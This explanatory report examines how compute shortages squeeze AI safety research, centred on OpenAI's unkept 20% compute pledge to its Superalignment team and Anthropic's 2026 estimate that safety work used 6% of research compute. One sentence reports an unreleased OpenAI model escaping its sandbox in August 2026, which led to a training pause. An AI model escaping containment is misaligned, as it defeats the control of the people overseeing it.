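# How compute shortages affect AI safety teams, university researchers and independent evaluators

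## How computing power is shared out when there is too little

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. The industry measures it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in the money spent on them. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first designed for drawing images but also suits the arithmetic of neural networks. "GPU" here also includes rival designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Running a finished model, called inference, takes more GPUs as use grows. Twice since 2023, buyers have wanted far more chips than suppliers could deliver, and some have gone without.

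Three groups have little to bargain with when computing power is scarce. Safety teams work inside frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. These teams depend on their managers for chips. University researchers depend on grants and shared machines. Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, test the labs' models or practices and often need the labs' cooperation to do it.

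### What a frontier lab does with its chips

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute among three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for people who pay to have questions answered or code written. Capability research aims to make models more able by training new ones and trying out better techniques. Safety research aims to lower the chance that models do harm, and includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and risk testing. Safeguard compute, which is used to check models already in service, is worth counting separately as a fourth use. It runs classifiers that catch misuse and monitors that watch AI agents. It tends to grow with customer traffic, so it behaves more like the compute for serving customers than like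 research compute.

Public figures on the split are rough. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and training, with a larger research share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research portion went to experiments, not to the final training runs that produce a finished model. Gan's figures for Anthropic come from the registration statement the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent between January and June 2026. The rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users.

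These uses compete because most chips can switch between them. In a passage of the filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic called its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. It added that demand has historically exceeded available capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company has also spent years on software that assigns work across four families of chip and several cloud providers.

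A lab can move most of its chips between uses, so an hour spent on an interpretability experiment is an hour not spent serving customers or training the next model. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of the labs' models on their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may lack the control to move that capacity to research. Anthropic also warned investors that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them.

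### The size of the pool

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

To compare labs that use different chips, Epoch AI converts everything into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Its estimates for December 2025 carry wide margins, widest for the two labs that share a parent company's chips with other businesses:

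| Lab | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total on that date at about 16 million, so the five labs would have a little under two fifths. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the working total falls to about 12 million and the labs' share rises to about half. OpenAI alone had perhaps 10 to 15 percent. The rest of the world's AI chips run smaller companies' models, freely downloadable models, the recommender systems behind social media feeds, and scientific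 applications.

The labs did not hold most of the chips, but they were the fastest-growing buyers, which matters more for everyone else's next purchase. As a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five.

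### Two shortages and a lull

The first shortage followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI, but buyers of its H100 chips still commonly waited months for delivery.

Supply then caught up. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, an article for a GPU infrastructure vendor, counted more than 300 rental providers and put the price of an H100 at $2.85 to $3.50 an hour in December 2025, down from a peak of $8. Crosley dates that peak to late 2024, but a market index in the same article was only $3.06 in September 2024, so the $8 was probably a high posted rate and not what most renters paid. The index also fell, to $2.36 by June 2025, so prices clearly dropped.

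The lull ended in early 2026, and this time a jump in use caused the shortage. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more inference than chats do. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth but that demand was growing at an annualized rate of eighty times, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for GPUs at cloud companies large and small, with H100 rental prices up 40 percent. The hourly price of the newer B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to an index that Tunguz (2026) follows. By May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent across the industry that year and named Anthropic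 and OpenAI as the most likely causes.

The gap between demand and supply is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put supply growth at three to four times. But the estimate of current demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, a twentyfold range, and better software keeps raising the number of tokens a chip can produce.

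Computing power was still scarce in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing about 2.5 times a year, slower than in 2023. In a topic overview updated on November 18 and listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price of the newest chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. Part of that rise comes from a change in what providers list, since the newest group includes Nvidia's B200 and B300, which had barely reached the market in 2024. The price of chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips got cheaper. The shortage has therefore been much milder for people whose work can run on older chips than for those who need the newest.

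### Price, queues, contracts and quotas

Price is the simplest way to ration computing power. Sellers charge more until enough buyers drop out, and those with fixed budgets drop out first. $100,000 bought about 43,000 hours on a B200 at the early March price, but only about 20,000 six weeks later.

When sellers do not raise prices far enough, buyers wait. They may wait months for delivery, queue for time on a shared university cluster, or face a daily cap on how much they can use a model. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages that spring. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) added that the downtime pushed some business clients to competitors. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, cites a survey from that November in which limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62 percent of companies using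 Anthropic's Claude, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini.

Large buyers avoid much of this by signing long-term contracts. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the chips go into use. Forlini lists contracts worth $417 billion that begin in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years, with at least $125 billion more starting later. Lenders also finance new chips against these contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes one deal in which Anthropic committed to lease TPU systems for five years. A company created for the deal borrowed the money to buy them and repays it from Anthropic's rent. Only customers that lenders trust to pay for five years can get compute this way.

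Contracts do not remove the risk, even for the largest labs. Axios points out that a lab often has to buy capacity before it knows how much its customers will want. When Anthropic underestimates demand, it buys more expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that it bought $5.0 billion of this compute in one quarter. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell competing AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first.

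Organizations usually don't charge their own teams for computing power. Instead, managers give each team a quota of chips for a set period, such as a month. They can also close a project to free up chips. The newsletter FutureParty lists OpenAI's video generator Sora among the products cut in 2026 to free up compute, but doesn't explain how the company made that decision.

The three groups face different combinations of these forms of rationing. Safety teams don't pay rental bills themselves, because the lab contracts for computing power. They are given quotas and queue for the machines those quotas cover. High prices still affect them indirectly, because managers could get more for the same chips elsewhere. University researchers pay the rental price when they use a commercial cloud and queue when they use a shared cluster. Few can sign long contracts for capacity, because a grant may last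 only three years.

Independent evaluators often need access to a model more than they need their own chips. They pay the lab's price for each token and run into its usage limits, unless the lab gives them API credits, which let them use its models free or at a discount. These credits come with a quota, and managers at the company being tested decide how large it is.

### Why a shortage does not cut evenly

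Under economists' standard rule for dividing a scarce input, a lab gains most when the last chip-hour is worth the same in every use. If one more hour for customers were worth more than the last hour in research, managers would move hours from research to customers until the two values were equal. The rule relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each further hour in a given use adds less than the one before. Gan's baseline for capability research has diminishing returns, with half the compute giving about 71 percent of the pace.

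An example with invented numbers shows how a fall in supply can affect customers and safety research differently. Suppose a lab's managers value the next hour of compute for customers at 12 − 0.2c, where c is the number of hours customers already have, and the next hour for safety research at 5 − 0.1s, where s is the number of hours it already has. With 80 hours to divide, the best split is 50 for customers and 30 for safety research, and the last hour is worth 2 in each. If the lab loses 15 hours, the best split becomes 45 and 20, and the last hour is worth 3 in each. The 19 percent cut in the lab's compute reduces customers' hours by 10 percent and safety research's by a third.

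When the value of each extra hour falls in a straight line, as it does here, the proportion of its hours that a use loses equals the rise in the cutoff (here from 2 to 3) divided by the gap between the value of its first hour and the old cutoff. The gap is 10 for customers and 3 for safety research, so customers lose a tenth of their hours and safety research loses a third. The use whose first hour managers value least therefore loses the largest proportion.

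That conclusion depends on the shape of the curves. Gan values customer services by the square root of the amount supplied, a common choice in economic models. If managers valued every use that way, a shortage would cut every use by the same percentage. Outsiders cannot observe how managers value each use, so the rule gives them a reason to expect uneven cuts but no way to estimate how uneven they will be.

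However, safety research probably starts at a disadvantage in such a comparison, for two reasons. First, its benefits are delayed. If a lab wants a 25 percent annual return, a dollar of benefit three years away is worth about 51 cents today. Second, much of the benefit goes to outsiders. A method that prevents a serious accident also protects the public and rival companies, and the lab earns nothing from protecting them. If an hour of research is worth $10 to the world three years from now, and the lab captures a third of that, its managers would value the hour at about $1.70 today.

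A project can keep its compute during a shortage even when its benefit is distant. By Forlini's figures, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If paying customers used no more than the 27 percent of compute spending that Gan derives for the half-year, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than seven dollars. Those customers were already hitting usage limits, yet the company put most of its compute elsewhere. Some went to free users and internal work, but much went to models that would earn nothing for months. Capability research can survive a shortage because the lab expects to sell the result. Safety research more often has a distant benefit that the lab cannot sell.

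Some safety work escapes cuts in computing power because it protects a lab's income. Risk testing that a lab must finish before releasing a model has a deadline, and missing it delays revenue. Safeguards that keep a product in service protect income every day. Managers may also value safety work more highly because they care about safety for its own sake, or because they fear regulators or bad publicity. Long-range research with no product waiting on it is the most exposed to cuts. Much university research is similarly exposed when a lab or cloud company decides whom to supply cheaply, as is outside testing, whose findings may even lose the lab a sale.

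A lab can take safety research out of this hour-by-hour comparison by reserving a minimum share of its compute for it, which managers may not move to other uses. OpenAI announced something close to this in July 2023, during the first shortage, when it promised a new safety effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

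## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short post published on July 5. It was setting up a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. At the time, OpenAI aligned its models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide further training. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected people to lose that ability as models became smarter than them, and it gave the new Superalignment team four years to find a solution. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

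The plan needed a great deal of compute because the team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, confirm that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a large scale. Leike told the podcast host Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the aim was to "turn compute into alignment". A model critiques another model's work better when it has more compute, and an automated researcher does more research on more chips.

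Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger one would raise doubts about whether OpenAI could still train frontier models. He thought the commitment was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and possibly more than all the others combined.

In an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the promise's potential value at more than a billion dollars. A billion dollars over four years would have been $250 million a year, or roughly $10 million of compute per person per year for a team that had about 20 members at the start and about 25 at the end. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

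### What the wording allowed

OpenAI worded the commitment in two ways in the same post. In the opening paragraph, it said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence.

Within weeks, Leike told both Filan and Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "secured" compute meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had on order. Counting the orders made the promise larger, but suppliers had yet to deliver some of that compute. If OpenAI had 100 chips running and another 100 on order, 20 percent of the secured total would be 40 chips, or two fifths of those running. OpenAI could hardly have handed over that many at once, so some delay was likely from the start.

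The promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, while its total compute kept growing. Filan asked whether the company would commit the same share of new chips as they arrived, and Leike said only that it depended on how things went. The limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post reported in its headline that the project would "eat" a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Wiblin introduced it to listeners in similar terms.

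OpenAI also never settled how it would spread the compute over the four years. The main published account of what followed is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

The sentence can be read in all of these ways because "compute" can mean chips or the work they do. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its chips for four years, the team would get a fifth of the July 2023 capacity every year. If it set aside a fifth of one year's chip-hours and spread them over four years, the team would get a twentieth of that capacity each year.

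The difference matters more as OpenAI's computing capacity grows. In the table below, 100 units represent the computing OpenAI could do in a year with the capacity it had secured as of July 2023. The table assumes that total capacity then triples every year, which is about the rate at which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on compute has grown. The percentages are shares of each year's total.

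| Year | Total capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Someone who relied on the headlines would have expected a fifth of OpenAI's compute every year, or 800 units in total. Twenty units a year would total 80, and five units a year would total 20. The most generous reading gives the team forty times as much compute as the least generous. If capacity only doubled each year, it would still give fifteen times as much.

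OpenAI also promised the compute for work on aligning superintelligence, without reserving it for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. When Wiblin suggested that the team might have more compute per person than almost anyone, Leike said that this was the wrong way to think about it, because another team that was good at running methods on a large scale might end up using much of the 20 percent.

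However, not all safety work could count toward the 20 percent. OpenAI described the new effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Leike told Filan that the existing work probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. OpenAI would have reached 20 percent much more easily if it had counted their work.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

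Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, spoke to about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team got far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPU capacity for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

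The refusals are stronger evidence than the low share, because a low share alone could have meant that the team had not yet asked for more. In July 2023, Leike had told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute well and might need much less than 20 percent. He had also told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. But the team did ask for more, and OpenAI refused while the team's total was still nowhere near 20 percent. Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that a good plan would get the team even more than OpenAI had promised.

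Kahn's sources all said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI had based its pledge on that amount, so the growth of its compute after the announcement does not explain the gap either.

The team still published research. Its best-known paper, on "weak-to-strong generalization", came out in December 2023. It addressed a problem Leike had described to Filan that summer: people can supervise a model on easy tasks, but need it to behave well on tasks too hard for them to check. The researchers used a model of about GPT-2's ability to stand in for the human supervisor and label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They found that GPT-4 could do considerably better than its supervisor. With an added training technique, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

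The team could do useful work on a small allocation. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas but did not say what they were, so nobody outside the company can judge how much research was lost.

### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, one of the directors, voted for the firing. He had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records testimony from October 2025, he said he had thought at the time that dismissal was appropriate. OpenAI's staff rebelled. Within days Sutskever had expressed regret and voted to bring Altman back, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

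Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he formally remained an employee until the following May. Some news reports said he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he played no part in it after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only team member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's compute.

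Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the crisis. One disagreed, saying the team had struggled from the beginning. Both accounts imply that the team had some trouble before the crisis, so they differ mostly on how bad it was between July and November 2023.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on May 17 that Leike had explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. Kahn quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months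 and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

Leike gave no numbers and did not mention the 20 percent in these passages. Still, he had led the team, and he was the only person at the time to complain publicly about the shortage under his own name. His phrase "the past few months" also fits the account of the five sources who said access worsened after November.

OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team ten months into its planned four-year effort and moving them elsewhere in the company.

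OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had answered Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more testing of models then in development and less theoretical work on how to make much more powerful ones safe. According to Kahn, their reply did not address the missing compute.

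The company described the change as folding the researchers into its wider research organization. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set one group against the other. That is a reasonable argument for integrating the researchers, but it has little to do with how much compute they should get. OpenAI had promised the compute for work on superalignment, so it could have kept the 20 percent commitment after moving the researchers.

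### The estimate of 1 to 2 percent

Kahn's sources described the team's shortfall only in general terms. Almost two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's "oldest cluster with the worst chips".

They also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI did not deny the estimate of 1 to 2 percent.

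The estimate is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To compare the two, suppose again that capacity triples in a year, starting from 100 units in July 2023. It would have reached about 250 units after ten months, when the team came to an end. The team would then have used compute at a rate of between 1 unit a year (1 percent of 100) and 5 units a year (2 percent of 250). That is at most a quarter of the 20 units a year it would have had if OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity. It would have matched the much weaker reading of the pledge, five units a year, only at the top of the range and in its last weeks. The estimated 1 to 2 percent is also well below the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for safety in 2026, although one team's share is not directly comparable with a whole company's safety work.

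The figure may be even lower because the chips were old. If the four people were counting chip-hours, and a chip in the old cluster did a third of the work of a new one, 2 percent of the chip-hours would be about 0.7 percent of the work.

The two investigations may not be fully independent, because the team had only about 25 members and some of the same people may have spoken to both. These sources may also have resented how OpenAI had treated them. But those who spoke to Kahn took a risk, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the terms. The sources agree that the team received far less than the promised 20%, though the exact figure is uncertain.

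Altman later told the *New Yorker*, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

OpenAI did move resources toward safety in August 2026, when it paused its frontier training efforts after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). So OpenAI's leaders can redirect resources from capability research when they consider a risk urgent. But they were responding to an incident, whereas the Superalignment team had asked for compute to work on a problem that had not yet arisen.

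### What came out at the Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. A broken promise on safety might have helped his case, and a trial can bring out internal budgets and sworn testimony. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers to avoid wider concerns about AI. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

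Rosie Campbell, one of two witnesses who spoke about the team, had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, AGI Readiness (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving AGI Readiness. According to The Mendocino Voice, the company announced the end of the Superalignment team at the same time, but Kahn's article from May 2024 shows that this had happened months earlier.

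When OpenAI's side cross-examined Campbell, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products took computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike had argued in 2023 that his own part of the mission did need it, since his team's whole strategy was to spend large amounts of compute on alignment.

Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to a WIRED report that AI News (2026) reposted. Neither witness appears to have told the jury how much compute the team received or what the company meant by 20 percent. The jury found for OpenAI on May 18, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but it was not deciding whether the company had kept its promise to the team.

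### Why the team got so little

The Superalignment team started in the middle of the first shortage, when some of the compute OpenAI had "secured" was still on order. Altman clearly thought the world needed many more chips. Farrow and Marantz write that in February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* described his idea for a chip venture with an investment of five to seven trillion dollars.

But even if late deliveries had left OpenAI with only half the chips it expected, it could still have given the team a fifth of them. A shortage can explain why every team at OpenAI got less than it wanted, but not why this team got 1 or 2 percent. The shortage did make the promise harder to keep, because other teams were asking for the same chips.

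The Superalignment team's main competitors for chips were probably the researchers working on OpenAI's frontier models, not its customers. Epoch AI estimates that customers used less of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than research and training did, so OpenAI could have supplied the team from its research compute without taking any from ChatGPT. Leike himself said in July 2023 that a much larger pledge would get in the way of training frontier models. He later blamed products, which fits Campbell's testimony about the company's change of focus, and frontier models do become products in the end.

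The loss of Sutskever could explain why things got worse after November 2023. But if Kahn's dissenting source is right, the team was already short of compute before then, which his loss cannot explain. The estimate of 1 to 2 percent is undated, so it could describe either period. The team's quarterly budgets from before and after the crisis would show whether the shortage came first, but they are not public.

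OpenAI never turned its public promise into a rule for the people who drew up the budgets, so the team needed a powerful advocate to get its compute. Nobody had defined how to count the 20 percent or when it was due, and later proposals for reserved shares try to specify both. Every quarter, the team had to compete with projects expected to produce a better model or more revenue, and long-range safety research tends to lose that competition. If Murati did call the commitment unrealistic, at least one of the executives who decided on the team's requests did not feel bound by it.

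The promise's vague wording accounts for more of the evidence than any other explanation. It fits both a team that struggled from the start and one that managed until its advocate left. The wording allowed OpenAI's leaders to refuse each request without admitting that they were breaking the promise, although the refusals also required someone to prefer other uses for the chips.

The commitment, as OpenAI had worded it, did not end when the company disbanded the team, because the compute was for the problem of aligning superintelligence and the four years run until July 2027. Growth has also made the commitment far easier to keep. If capacity tripled every year, all of OpenAI's 2026 compute could supply the 20 units required by the least generous reading in under three days. It could supply the 80 units required by the reading of a fifth of July 2023 capacity for four years in eleven days.

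## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 about compute spent on safety

For three years after OpenAI made its promise, outsiders had to rely mostly on anonymous accounts to learn how much compute a lab's safety work received. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

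Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also reports how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Days earlier, Amodei had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other labs could take the same measurements. The company expects its numbers to shift if the labs do coordinate, and it plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor those numbers.

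### How Anthropic counted safety work

Anthropic had to sort its research jobs into safety work and other work, but many served both purposes. For example, training a model to admit what it doesn't know makes it both safer and a better product. Anthropic counted these mixed jobs as capability research. It also excluded the safeguard classifiers that check models in use. Both choices lower the figure, so 6 percent is closer to a minimum than to a midpoint.

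The rule for mixed work could greatly change the share of research compute a lab reports as safety work. If 6 percent went to purely safety work and another 10 percent to mixed projects, the lab would report 6 percent under Anthropic's rule and 16 percent under a looser rule that counted all the mixed work.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the strict rule. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that could support a limit on capability research, which companies would be tempted to evade by relabeling their work. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything a lab does as capability research, partly because they want companies to be able to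 spend their remaining compute on safety. A strict rule makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it understates safety work when used to measure a lab's effort.

A single week is also too short to show a trend. A large training run can take up much of a lab's research compute for weeks and then end, which changes every other project's share even if those projects use the same amount of compute. Anthropic's 6 percent could have been 4 percent in a month with a larger run, or 8 percent in a month with a smaller one.

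Press reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12 percent, measures, but the disagreement doesn't affect the 6 percent figure. EconoTimes describes the 12 percent as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research, while other accounts describe it as the share of that AI-driven research devoted to safety. EconoTimes is probably right, because it reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would have to measure that share before it could limit it. If so, the two figures shouldn't be added together, because agents can do safety research too and the figures overlap.

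### The share of all compute

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute only. If research takes half of a lab's compute, 6 percent of research compute is 3 percent of the total.

Research probably takes more than half of Anthropic's compute. By Gan's figures, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the figure were exactly 73 percent and all of it were research, safety's share of the total would be 4.4 percent. The true share is probably lower, because some of that compute went to free users and the company's internal use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical lab disclosure in which 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and 4 percent to other research, including safety. The other research is therefore about 6 percent of all research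 compute in that example.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI's Superalignment team requires the same adjustment. The team reportedly received 1 to 2 percent of all of OpenAI's compute, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is 3 or 4 percent, and the gap between the two companies is smaller than it first appears.

Even a small share of Anthropic's compute spending is a large sum. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure. Three percent of that is about $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion over a year. That is almost five times the $250 million a year that OpenAI's 2023 promise may have been worth.

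### Does the share measure effort?

Plenty of safety work, such as designing tests for dangerous behavior and reading records of what a model did, takes people's time but few chips. Experiments can be cheap too. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap they were assigned, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. At that rate, $23 million a week would cover the compute for more than 1,200 projects of that size each week.

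More efficient methods can also lower safety's share of compute. Suppose safety work uses 6 of a lab's 100 units of research compute, and the safety researchers then find a way to get the same results with 3. If the lab gives the other 3 units to capability research, safety's share falls from 6% to 3%, even though the researchers learn as much as before. Inefficient safety code raises the share and makes a lab look more committed to safety.

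Safety compute can grow rapidly even as its share of total compute falls. If Anthropic's compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the company could halve safety's share over a year and its safety researchers would still have twice as much compute as before.

Whether they would then be better off depends on the problem. If a problem takes a fixed amount of compute to solve, only the total matters. But if each new model brings new problems that researchers have to study on that model, safety research has to keep up with capability research, and a falling share means it is falling behind. The second case seems more common in risk testing, where the work starts again with every model. It is less clear whether it applies to interpretability, where a method that works on one model may also work on the next.

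Anthropic argues that the figure is worth publishing because compute is the main input to AI development, so how a lab divides it shows the lab's priorities and how they change over time. In a passage that Wheatley quotes, it also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can inspect records of chip-hours, but there are no comparable records of how much thought a company gives to safety.

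The experiment with nine agents also supports the case for measuring compute. It cost $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work, or about $22.50 an hour. In 2023, a safety team used its compute mostly for experiments, and the company paid its researchers separately. When agents do the research, they run on the team's compute too, so its quota limits how much work of any kind it can do. Leike expected this when he described turning compute into alignment. As agents do more of the research, compute will become a better measure of effort, and a shortage will hurt safety teams more, even those with plenty of ideas.

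Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers only one week in July 2026, so readers can't tell whether it was a cut, an increase or the usual level. To show how the 2026 shortage affected safety research, Anthropic would need to publish the same share for a week in 2025, when chips were easier to get.

### Counting publications instead

Labs have no common standard for reporting how they divide their compute, so outsiders have looked for other measures. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counted publications, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to rate how likely each work was to be about safety based on its title, then estimated how each company's share of safety publications had changed over time.

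The results went against the companies' reputations. Anthropic's share had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had risen slightly. But the three companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and Finke suggested that Anthropic might just be talking more about its products while doing as much safety research as ever.

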